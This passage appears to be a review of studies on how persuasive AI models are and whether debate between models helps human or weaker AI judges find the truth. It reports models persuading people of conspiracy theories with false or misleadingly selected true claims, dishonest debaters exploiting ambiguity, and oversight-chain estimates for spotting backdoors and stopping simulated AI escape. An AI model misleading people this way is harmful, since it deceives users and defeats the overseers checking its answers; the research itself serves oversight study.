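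Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its success in promoting conspiracies by about two-thirds and barely affected its success in arguing against them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't really argue for the theory it was told to promote, and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard model without the instruction.

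The remaining effect shows that an argument can persuade people of a false conclusion with few false statements. Under the accuracy instruction, only 5.9% of the checkable claims for conspiracies were clearly false, down from 22.8%. A model can mislead with true facts by leaving out context or putting suggestive facts side by side. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. A judge who checked each statement separately would have found little wrong with many of these arguments.

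When instructed to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 tried in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in most of the others, so belief fell by 14 points. This is a clear advantage for truth in practice, but it comes from the way OpenAI built the model. The result can't show which side's arguments are more persuasive, because the model mostly refused to argue for the theories.

Participants in the last experiment also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for a theory raised that share by no more than about 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about a claim when their reputation depends on it. If so, making judges answer publicly for their verdicts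 might help, but Costello and colleagues did not test that.

### Why AI systems persuade

The conspiracy conversations with GPT-4o contained about 35 claims each, and other experiments suggest that the number of claims accounts for much of the persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each model received one of eight sets of instructions on how to persuade. Models told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those given the basic instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated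 with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The same instructions made some models much less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, told to supply facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tried generating at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. For open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody had asked for false claims.

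This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, among models that made the same total number of claims, those that made more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. The most likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of ones it can state accurately.

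Political issues also rarely have a side that is simply true, so these experiments measure the accuracy of individual claims and can't show whether true conclusions are more persuasive than false ones. The conspiracy experiments show that the accuracy of an argument's claims doesn't always match the truth of its conclusion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The people included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who could prepare in advance and earn cash prizes. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. They wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message.

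The researchers then limited the AI systems to messages of about the debaters' length and speed. The AI systems' advantage over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Since length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Slower, shorter messages also give people more time to think of objections. The coached debaters made about 54% more claims than before coaching and did not become significantly more persuasive, but the increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation.

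Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If listeners respond to the number of apparent facts and can't check them during the conversation, a speaker who invents facts can do as well as one who uses real ones.

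### Why the results differ

The main reason seems to be how much people knew beforehand. The conspiracy experiments recruited people who were unsure, and Jones and colleagues also found that true claims had almost no advantage among unsure people. The advantage appeared in the quiz, where most people would have been right on their own, and among people who were confidently right about the reasoning questions. General background may not be enough, since participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first but no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted more, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire.

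When unsure participants agreed with a claim, their agreement had a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it gave almost no evidence about whether the claim was true. This is a problem for scalable oversight, where the judge is likely to resemble those participants.

Whether a false claim persuades also depends on the kind of question. Listeners can sometimes work out for themselves that an answer to a logic problem is wrong, as with the sourdough starter, and the speaker may then have to give up. A speaker defending a false story about a secret government programme can just invent more evidence. In the conspiracy experiments, 89% of Gemini's supporting claims were false, compared with 41% of Claude's. Both models persuaded people, but Claude persuaded them more, so heavy lying was unnecessary, though it didn't stop Gemini from succeeding.

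Feedback lets people learn which adviser to distrust, so experiments without it may miss an advantage for true claims that would otherwise build up. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, which gave no feedback, advisers persuaded students in 89% of final conversations after being wrong four times and in 90% after being right four times. Students had resisted some of the earlier false claims but had not become more sceptical of the adviser that made them.

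The quiz takers did become more sceptical of Claude's wrong answers, agreeing with them about 1.6 points less with each question, while their agreement with its right answers did not fall significantly. They earned money for accuracy and knew that their partner's input might not be helpful, which may have made them more alert. People who had once stuck to a right answer against Claude also agreed with it less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. They may have learned from the episode or been harder to persuade all along, although no such difference appeared among people with human partners.

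Permission to lie affects how persuasive a model's case for a false claim can be. Jones and colleagues told their models they could produce false information, as did Costello and colleagues in the experiment with newer models, so neither result shows what would happen with a model required to stay accurate. The accuracy instruction gave truth a clear advantage, but this depended on the model identifying true claims correctly and following the instruction. If a developer rewarded a model only for persuading people, the training would favor ignoring the instruction whenever a false claim worked better.

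## Does hearing both sides lead human judges to the truth?

When a single persuader tries to convince an unsure listener, true claims do barely better than false ones. Debate adds an opponent who gains by pointing out what the persuader left out. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether this helps human judges, and their results range from no benefit to a 28-percentage-point rise in accuracy. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the judges could see for themselves and what the researchers compared debate with.

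### Short debates with the story at hand

The first experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and included one to three short quotations from the story.

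The judges were 194 online workers who chose between two answers. They could see the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. Three workers judged each of roughly 1,470 questions in each of three conditions, which gave about 4,400 judgements per condition.

| What judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The story | 68.0% |
| The story and both sides' quotations | 73.3% |
| The story, the quotations and both sides' arguments | 71.7% |

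These figures cover the half of the questions whose wrong answer passed both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Quotations improved judges' accuracy, and adding arguments did not improve it further. Longer arguments did sway judges slightly, with every ten extra words raising a side's share of the votes by about 1.2 points. But the arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones, so this effect did not improve accuracy.

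The writers had not replied to each other, so the same group added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgement, and let them abstain. When judges read the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant and nearly disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure.

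The debate was limited, with only one rebuttal. The baseline was also hard to beat, because the comparison judges already had the quotations both sides had chosen. In later experiments, judges could get such quotations only from the debaters.

### Longer debates over a hidden story

Michael and colleagues let judges see only the parts of the story that debaters quoted. Each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, and software confirmed that the quotations were word for word. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In 91% of debates, judges started out nearly undecided, between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. They could end the debate whenever they liked and lost a few points for each extra round.

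Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, which correspond to likelihood ratios of about 5.3 and 2.8. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text, so the higher accuracy after debates didn't come from showing judges more of the story.

Judges made mistakes for different reasons after debates and consultancies. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third, the judge had ended the debate too early, often right after changing their mind, so nobody could respond to their latest reasoning. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues argued that more skilful arguers would miss less in debates and mislead more judges by hiding evidence in consultancies. Their results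 with GPT-4 fit this, since judges were no more accurate after debates than after consultancies when GPT-4, a less skilful arguer, replaced the people.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not begin consultancies until June, when many judges already had practice. If practice helped, this would have favoured consultancy.

### The 2024 experiment with AI debaters

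Khan and colleagues kept the hidden story but used GPT-4 Turbo as both debaters and as the lone adviser. Sessions ran for three rounds. Each debater could write 150 words per round and an adviser 300, so judges read about the same amount either way. The researchers kept 21 of 30 recruits as judges, choosing them by how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

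| What judges had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% |
| A consultancy | 78% |
| A debate | 88% |

The 60% comes from 480 judgements on a different set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gap between the first and last rows is less exact than the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy. The 60% is presumably above chance (50%) because the wording of the answers sometimes gave a hint. For comparison, people who could read the stories scored 89% on the collection's hard questions, but Khan and colleagues had selected questions that readers found clearer than usual.

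Some judges could question the debaters between rounds. This did not affect their accuracy, which surprised the researchers, because questions should let a judge steer the debate toward whatever is still unclear.

The debaters had to support their claims with checked quotations. A program searched the story for an exact match to each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. Judges knew to trust only verified ones. Without this check, the debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story. The check does not establish that a passage means what the debater claims. For example, B's quotation from "The Cool War" was genuine but misleading.

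Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive through best-of-*N* selection:

1. The debater writes *N* different arguments for its side.
2. A program places each one opposite a dummy reply in which the opponent merely claims to be right.
3. A second model, which cannot see the story, reads each version and gives the probability that it would choose the debater's side.
4. The argument with the highest probability goes into the debate.

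The selecting model never learns which answer is right. In the experiment with 47 questions, *N* was 16.

As arguments were selected more heavily for persuasiveness, language-model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The evidence for human judges is thinner. They did worse when weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, did the debating, but that compares different models, not different amounts of selection. When people judged debates between GPT-4 models, their accuracy was between 86% and 92% in every batch, including a first batch with no selection. The batches used different questions, which could hide a small effect, but nobody has shown that selecting GPT-4's most persuasive arguments made people's verdicts more accurate.

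Verified quotations could explain why selecting for persuasiveness favoured the truth with AI judges. The more persuasive debaters used more of them, and longer ones. If a story usually contains better quotations for the right answer, a search for persuasive arguments is partly a search for good evidence. A lone adviser can search too, but nobody supplies the passages the adviser leaves out. In 74% of the mistaken verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. After debates, the most common problem was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, which happened in 67% of mistaken verdicts.

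Less encouragingly, the selecting model's ratings varied much more among candidate arguments for wrong answers than among those for right ones, so a long enough search could favour the wrong answers. Some of the difference may come from the rating scale, because a probability cannot go above 100% and the ratings of good arguments bunch together near the top. In any case, 16 candidates were too few for the false side to catch up.

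### How far hidden evidence explains the gain

Judges seem to have gained mostly by receiving evidence they lacked. A lone adviser who was wrong half the time still raised accuracy from 60% to 78%, which is 18 of the 28 points gained from hearing both sides. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

Khan and colleagues tested AI judges on transcripts with either the quotations or the arguments removed. Judges were least accurate when they saw arguments without quotations and most accurate when they saw quotations without arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the side with the wrong answer more. Parrish and colleagues had found something similar with human judges two years earlier.

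In this explanation, debate still helps because an opponent makes sure the judge sees the evidence on both sides. That would be useful whenever an AI system has read something its supervisor has not. But a supervisor may have every document and still be unable to follow the reasoning, and then a debater would have no hidden passage to quote. Khan and colleagues found that debates between models seldom helped a model judge when nothing was hidden from it.

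### Claims about COVID-19

A judge who cannot read the story has no opinion about Pashkov's motives, but people supervising AI systems will often have opinions about what they are judging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes an experiment with people who held strong views about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, the researchers chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. They judged whether claims were true, including one that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

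GPT-4o argued both sides in the debates and one side in the consultancies. It could cite reference sources that the judges had not read, so the judges again lacked some of the evidence, but they could also use their own knowledge. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and the baseline was each judge's answer before the session.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
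|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy was much larger in the mainstream group (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant), but only because consultancy made the mainstream group's judgments worse.

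The sceptics began almost as accurate as everyone else. Their general scepticism evidently didn't lead them to wrong answers on many of these claims, so the experiment is a weaker test of whether debate corrects false beliefs than its design suggests. People who started out wrong and at least 70% confident ended up right a third of the time after a debate and 42% of the time after a consultancy, but the difference was not significant.

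Debate was better at keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Judges with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The consultancies provide another measure of the truth advantage. Advisers who disagreed with the judge's first answer changed it 75% of the time when they were defending the truth and 51% of the time when they were not, a ratio of about 1.5.

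Judges were also too confident, particularly those who were more than 80% sure. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231, and considerably worse after consultancies, scoring 0.335.

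### The 2026 experiment with 507 people

Carro and colleagues designed their questions so that a false general belief would lead people to a false specific answer. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each of ten scientific and technological developments. For example, participants first said whether people had ever built working supersonic aircraft, then chose between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s. In the true account, the government banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. In the false one, it funded exploratory research and gave up when supersonic travel proved unworkable.

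Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The debater with the false statement also had to defend the false general belief. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

The judges could see everything the debaters had been given, but they lacked the background knowledge. They also had no verified quotations, and the researchers told them not to look anything up, so they had to weigh one model's claims against another's. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier cases.

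| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy changed more minds, but about as many for the worse as for the better. It also raised average confidence the most, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

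The debate judges started ten points lower than the consultancy judges, so they had more room to improve. They finished about nine points higher, but that gap could be due to chance in groups of this size. The evidence for debate is that, among the people who changed their minds, 19 moved toward the correct answer and 4 moved away from it.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same development. If the debate had corrected their general belief, they should have done better on the new question. They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. This result was not significantly better than guessing, so the benefit could be zero, though Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the benefit carries over.

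#### Panels of people

To see whether several judges do better than one, Carro and colleagues put together 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. They formed the groups afterwards from answers they already had, so the members never met. They determined each group's decision both by simple majority and by weighting each vote in proportion to the person's confidence.

Majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for any method in the human experiments. After the debate, weighted voting was right for only two more groups out of 72 than majority voting, which is little reason to prefer it.

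If three judges make independent mistakes and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote should be right 64.8% of the time. The gain can be larger when judges are more accurate. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six verdicts on the same question in their 2024 experiment, weighting each by confidence, accuracy after debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

Judges became more confident after discussion, but not significantly more accurate. In one condition, 127 people judged a debate alone and then discussed it in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, 105 people joined a discussion with two language models, one arguing for each statement. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant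 change, and their confidence also rose.

#### Confident verdicts

More confident verdicts were more often right. Among about 220 people who had each judged a debate alone, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Raising the threshold to 85% brought accuracy to 75% but left only 28% of the verdicts. Filtering by confidence worked better for Khan and colleagues' judges, who were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts and right in 94% of those.

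A developer could use such a threshold to decide which verdicts to train on. But the most confident judges of the detective stories were right less than half the time, and confidence rose without any gain in accuracy after consultancies and group discussions. A debater trained to win might learn to make judges confident, and more wrong verdicts would then pass the threshold.

### The same debates with AI judges

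Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from language models. Without any instruction about what to believe, the models already knew most of the answers:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

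Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The results were probably mixed partly because judges can't learn much from a debate when they already know the facts.

To make the models more like the human participants, the researchers told half of them to hold the true general belief and half to hold the false one. Debate helped some models, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, but had little effect on others. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward whatever belief it had been given. After debates, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Among people who had started with the false belief, by contrast, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%.

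This does not show that models are more stubborn than people. The models were told to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if they met strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may just have given more weight to the first instruction.

The researchers then had panels of three or seven AI judges discuss each debate, with the true or false belief in the majority by one judge. Some panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed several models. The table shows how often judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion:

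| Panel | Minority judge was right | Minority judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one, although in panels of three they had been slightly more confident. In mixed panels, judges with the wrong answer gave in more often. This difference between uniform and mixed panels was clear with seven judges, but with three it could be due to chance.

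Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The evidence is indirect, because that idea is about debaters who gain by exposing each other, and these judges were trying to agree. Carro and colleagues also offer another explanation, that copies given the false belief may have held to it more firmly. Being outnumbered had more effect on whether judges changed their answers than being wrong did. In uniform panels of three, minority judges changed their answer 25% of the time and majority judges 8%.

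Requiring a uniform panel to agree cut its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped only the mixed panels of seven, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personal backgrounds to imitate, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

### Comparing the gains

The baselines differ, so the gains below are hard to compare directly. The last column is easier to compare because it depends only on how often the final verdicts were right.

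| Experiment | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy after debate | Likelihood ratio of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 73.3% (story and quotations) | 71.7% | 2.5 |
| Michael and colleagues | 74% (consultancy) | 84% | 5.3 |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% (no help) | 88% | 7.3 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2% (first answer) | 70.1% | 2.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, single judges | 41.3% (first answer) | 57.6% | 1.4 |
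| Carro and colleagues, weighted votes | 45.8% (first answers) | 65.3% | 1.9 |

The two highest ratios come from experiments in which the judge could not see the story and software checked the quotations. Where judges had beliefs of their own and no checked quotations, debate still moved them toward the truth, but they ended up wrong much more often. The debaters in the 2026 experiment were far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, so weak debaters are unlikely to explain the higher error rate.

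The single judges in the 2026 experiment improved by 16 points, more than the judges of the COVID-19 claims. The improvement was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce so large a change. But 39 of the 92 judges still chose the false statement, so the verdicts were not very reliable. If an answer starts with a 20% chance of being right, a verdict with a ratio of 1.4 raises that to only about 25%, while a ratio of 7.3 would raise it to about 65%.

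Many of the remaining mistakes also went in the same direction. People who began with the false general belief were still wrong more than half the time after every kind of session, including debate. Voting did not remove this systematic error. Weighted panels were right 86% of the time when most of their members had started with the true belief, and 44% of the time when most had started with the false one.

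## Can weaker AI judges tell which side is right?

Kenton and colleagues generated about five million model responses to compare debate with its alternatives on nine kinds of task. Paying people to judge on that scale would be too expensive, so researchers often use a language model weaker than the debaters as the judge. They hope a weak model judging a strong one will behave somewhat like a person judging an AI system that knows more than people do.

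Weak models resemble human judges in some respects. They can know less than the debaters, reason less well or see fewer documents, and researchers can vary each of these. But models mostly learn to answer questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is less familiar to them. Their Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its abilities would predict, perhaps because they preferred arguments from other Gemini models. In the 2026 experiments with assigned beliefs, debate moved people away from a false belief but moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward one.

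Models also serve as judges in their own right. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model scores outputs during training in place of people. It needs to judge well, whether or not it judges as a person would.

### Judges with and without the evidence

In the main experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro debated and four models judged. All of these models are now far behind the best. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate made every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than it was unaided. But all four were more accurate when they could read the text than when they relied on debate.

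In five other tasks, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and common misconceptions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The results were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues consider the middle two rows the most informative. Gemma was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters because it was the same model. One modest gain in four comparisons is weak evidence that debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge.

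They also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Half were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those 12 the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Refuting a lie may be easier than telling one, but the refutation only helps if the judge can follow it. In six of the other 12, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater interpreted it in whatever way suited its answer.

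Debate looked better when Kenton and colleagues let a model choose which answer to argue for. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges who heard only this model believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

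### A critic who is free to agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to judges who can see everything, using newer models and a different kind of debate. They used 976 programming problems, where a solution had to pass hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-2, where it had to match a hidden grid exactly. A debate went as follows:

1. A model called the proposer writes a solution.
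2. The same model, acting as a critic, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees.
3. Both argue for their positions in two rounds of speeches.
4. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the speeches, and labels the solution correct or incorrect.

In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1. For one label, such as "correct", the F1 score is

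F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Here, hits are correct solutions the judge approves, false alarms are wrong solutions it approves, and misses are correct solutions it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the same score calculated for the label "incorrect".

If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all is 80% accurate, but its F1 is 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which average to a macro-F1 of 0.44. A judge who correctly labels 80% of the correct solutions and 80% of the incorrect ones is also 80% accurate, but has a macro-F1 of 0.74.

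Here are the results for the five pairings of debater and judge, with macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Task | Debaters (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |
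| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |

The gains in the first three rows were statistically significant, but the changes in the last two were not. Simpler instructions to the judge cut the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this figure more reliable, so their overall range is 7 to 16 points.

Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to endorse fewer wrong solutions, with a rate 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in consultancy. The share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception, because without any arguments it tended to reject too many correct solutions. Adding the critic's opening made it accept 33 points more of the correct solutions, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

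### Why the critic helped some judges

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims, for instance by tracing a proposed counterexample through the code, instead of summarising what each side said.

The condition about the critic explains why a large difference in problem-solving ability wasn't enough. A judge has little to gain from a critic that is no better at classifying solutions. The larger gpt-oss model solved more problems than its judge but was slightly worse at classifying solutions. In the last pairing, the critic's lead in classifying was only 0.7 points.

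To examine the condition about checking, Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of verdicts that turned out to be right. They recorded how often the judge had worked through the solution for itself:

| Judge | Consultancy | Full debate | Critic's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
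| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The last two judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. They are also the two that debate didn't help.

The evidence for this condition is weaker than the table suggests, because a judge could also improve by copying a better critic without checking anything. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, which could result from either copying or successful checking. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. Testing that would require pairing a strong critic with a judge that doesn't check. Checking probably matters more when the critic has a reason to mislead, since a judge that copies would accept the critic's false claims.

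Checking can also go wrong. The original instructions told judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example themselves. In some debates where both sides had endorsed a solution, Qwen3.5-35B invented a counterexample, made an arithmetic mistake in working through it and rejected the solution. Elasky and colleagues then tried simpler instructions and a stronger judge on the same debates:

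| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 |

Consultancy scores rose by almost 13 points from the first row to the last, while debate scores hardly moved. By the last row, debate's advantage was no longer statistically significant. A judge that can classify solutions well on its own needs the critic less. Debate should therefore be most useful to a judge that is much worse than the critic at finding errors but can still check an error the critic points out.

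### One critique or a longer exchange

Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening speech. In the pairings where debate helped, removing the later speeches made no measurable difference, and judges reached the same verdict with or without them 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three.

In the original argument for debate, the exchange mattered more, because a liar was supposed to lose as the two sides narrowed their dispute to a single fact. On a programming problem, the critic can open by naming an input that makes the program fail, so there may be nothing left to narrow. Longer exchanges might still help on questions where nobody can test the opening objection so directly. They might also help in training, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

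Adding another consultant did not help the judge as much as adding a critic. Elasky and colleagues tested this in both Qwen pairings, with the additional consultant writing and defending a separate solution. The judge's score rose by 2.1 points in the stronger pairing, which was not statistically significant, and fell by 5.6 points in the weaker one.

Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and they call their explanation a hypothesis. The three successful pairings had the most capable models and included both puzzle pairings, so general ability or the type of task could explain some of the difference. The experiment could also have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points in the two unsuccessful pairings.

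### A wider gap between judge and debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind the model it oversees. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They had 13 models debate questions from four collections and judge the debates, and gave each model one Elo rating as a debater and another as a judge. A judge won if it chose the right answer, so a judge rated equal to the debaters is right half the time, and one rated 100 points higher is right 64% of the time.

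On three of the four collections, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On the fourth, general ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues had expected the result for debaters because debate is adversarial. Presumably, a stronger liar usually faces a stronger opponent.

They used these trends to study a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Three steps that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the best number of steps for each of four tasks and estimated the chance of success when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer:

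| Task | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden villain in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is less impressive than it looks because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games. The estimates generally fall as the gap grows, and debate's levels off at about 50%, where the judge does no better than chance.

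These figures are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. A gap of 400 points would mean that people prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. Each collection also supplied only 20 questions. The figures are a reason to expect trouble with very weak judges, but they can't establish how weak a judge must be before it occurs.

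### Questions without an answer key

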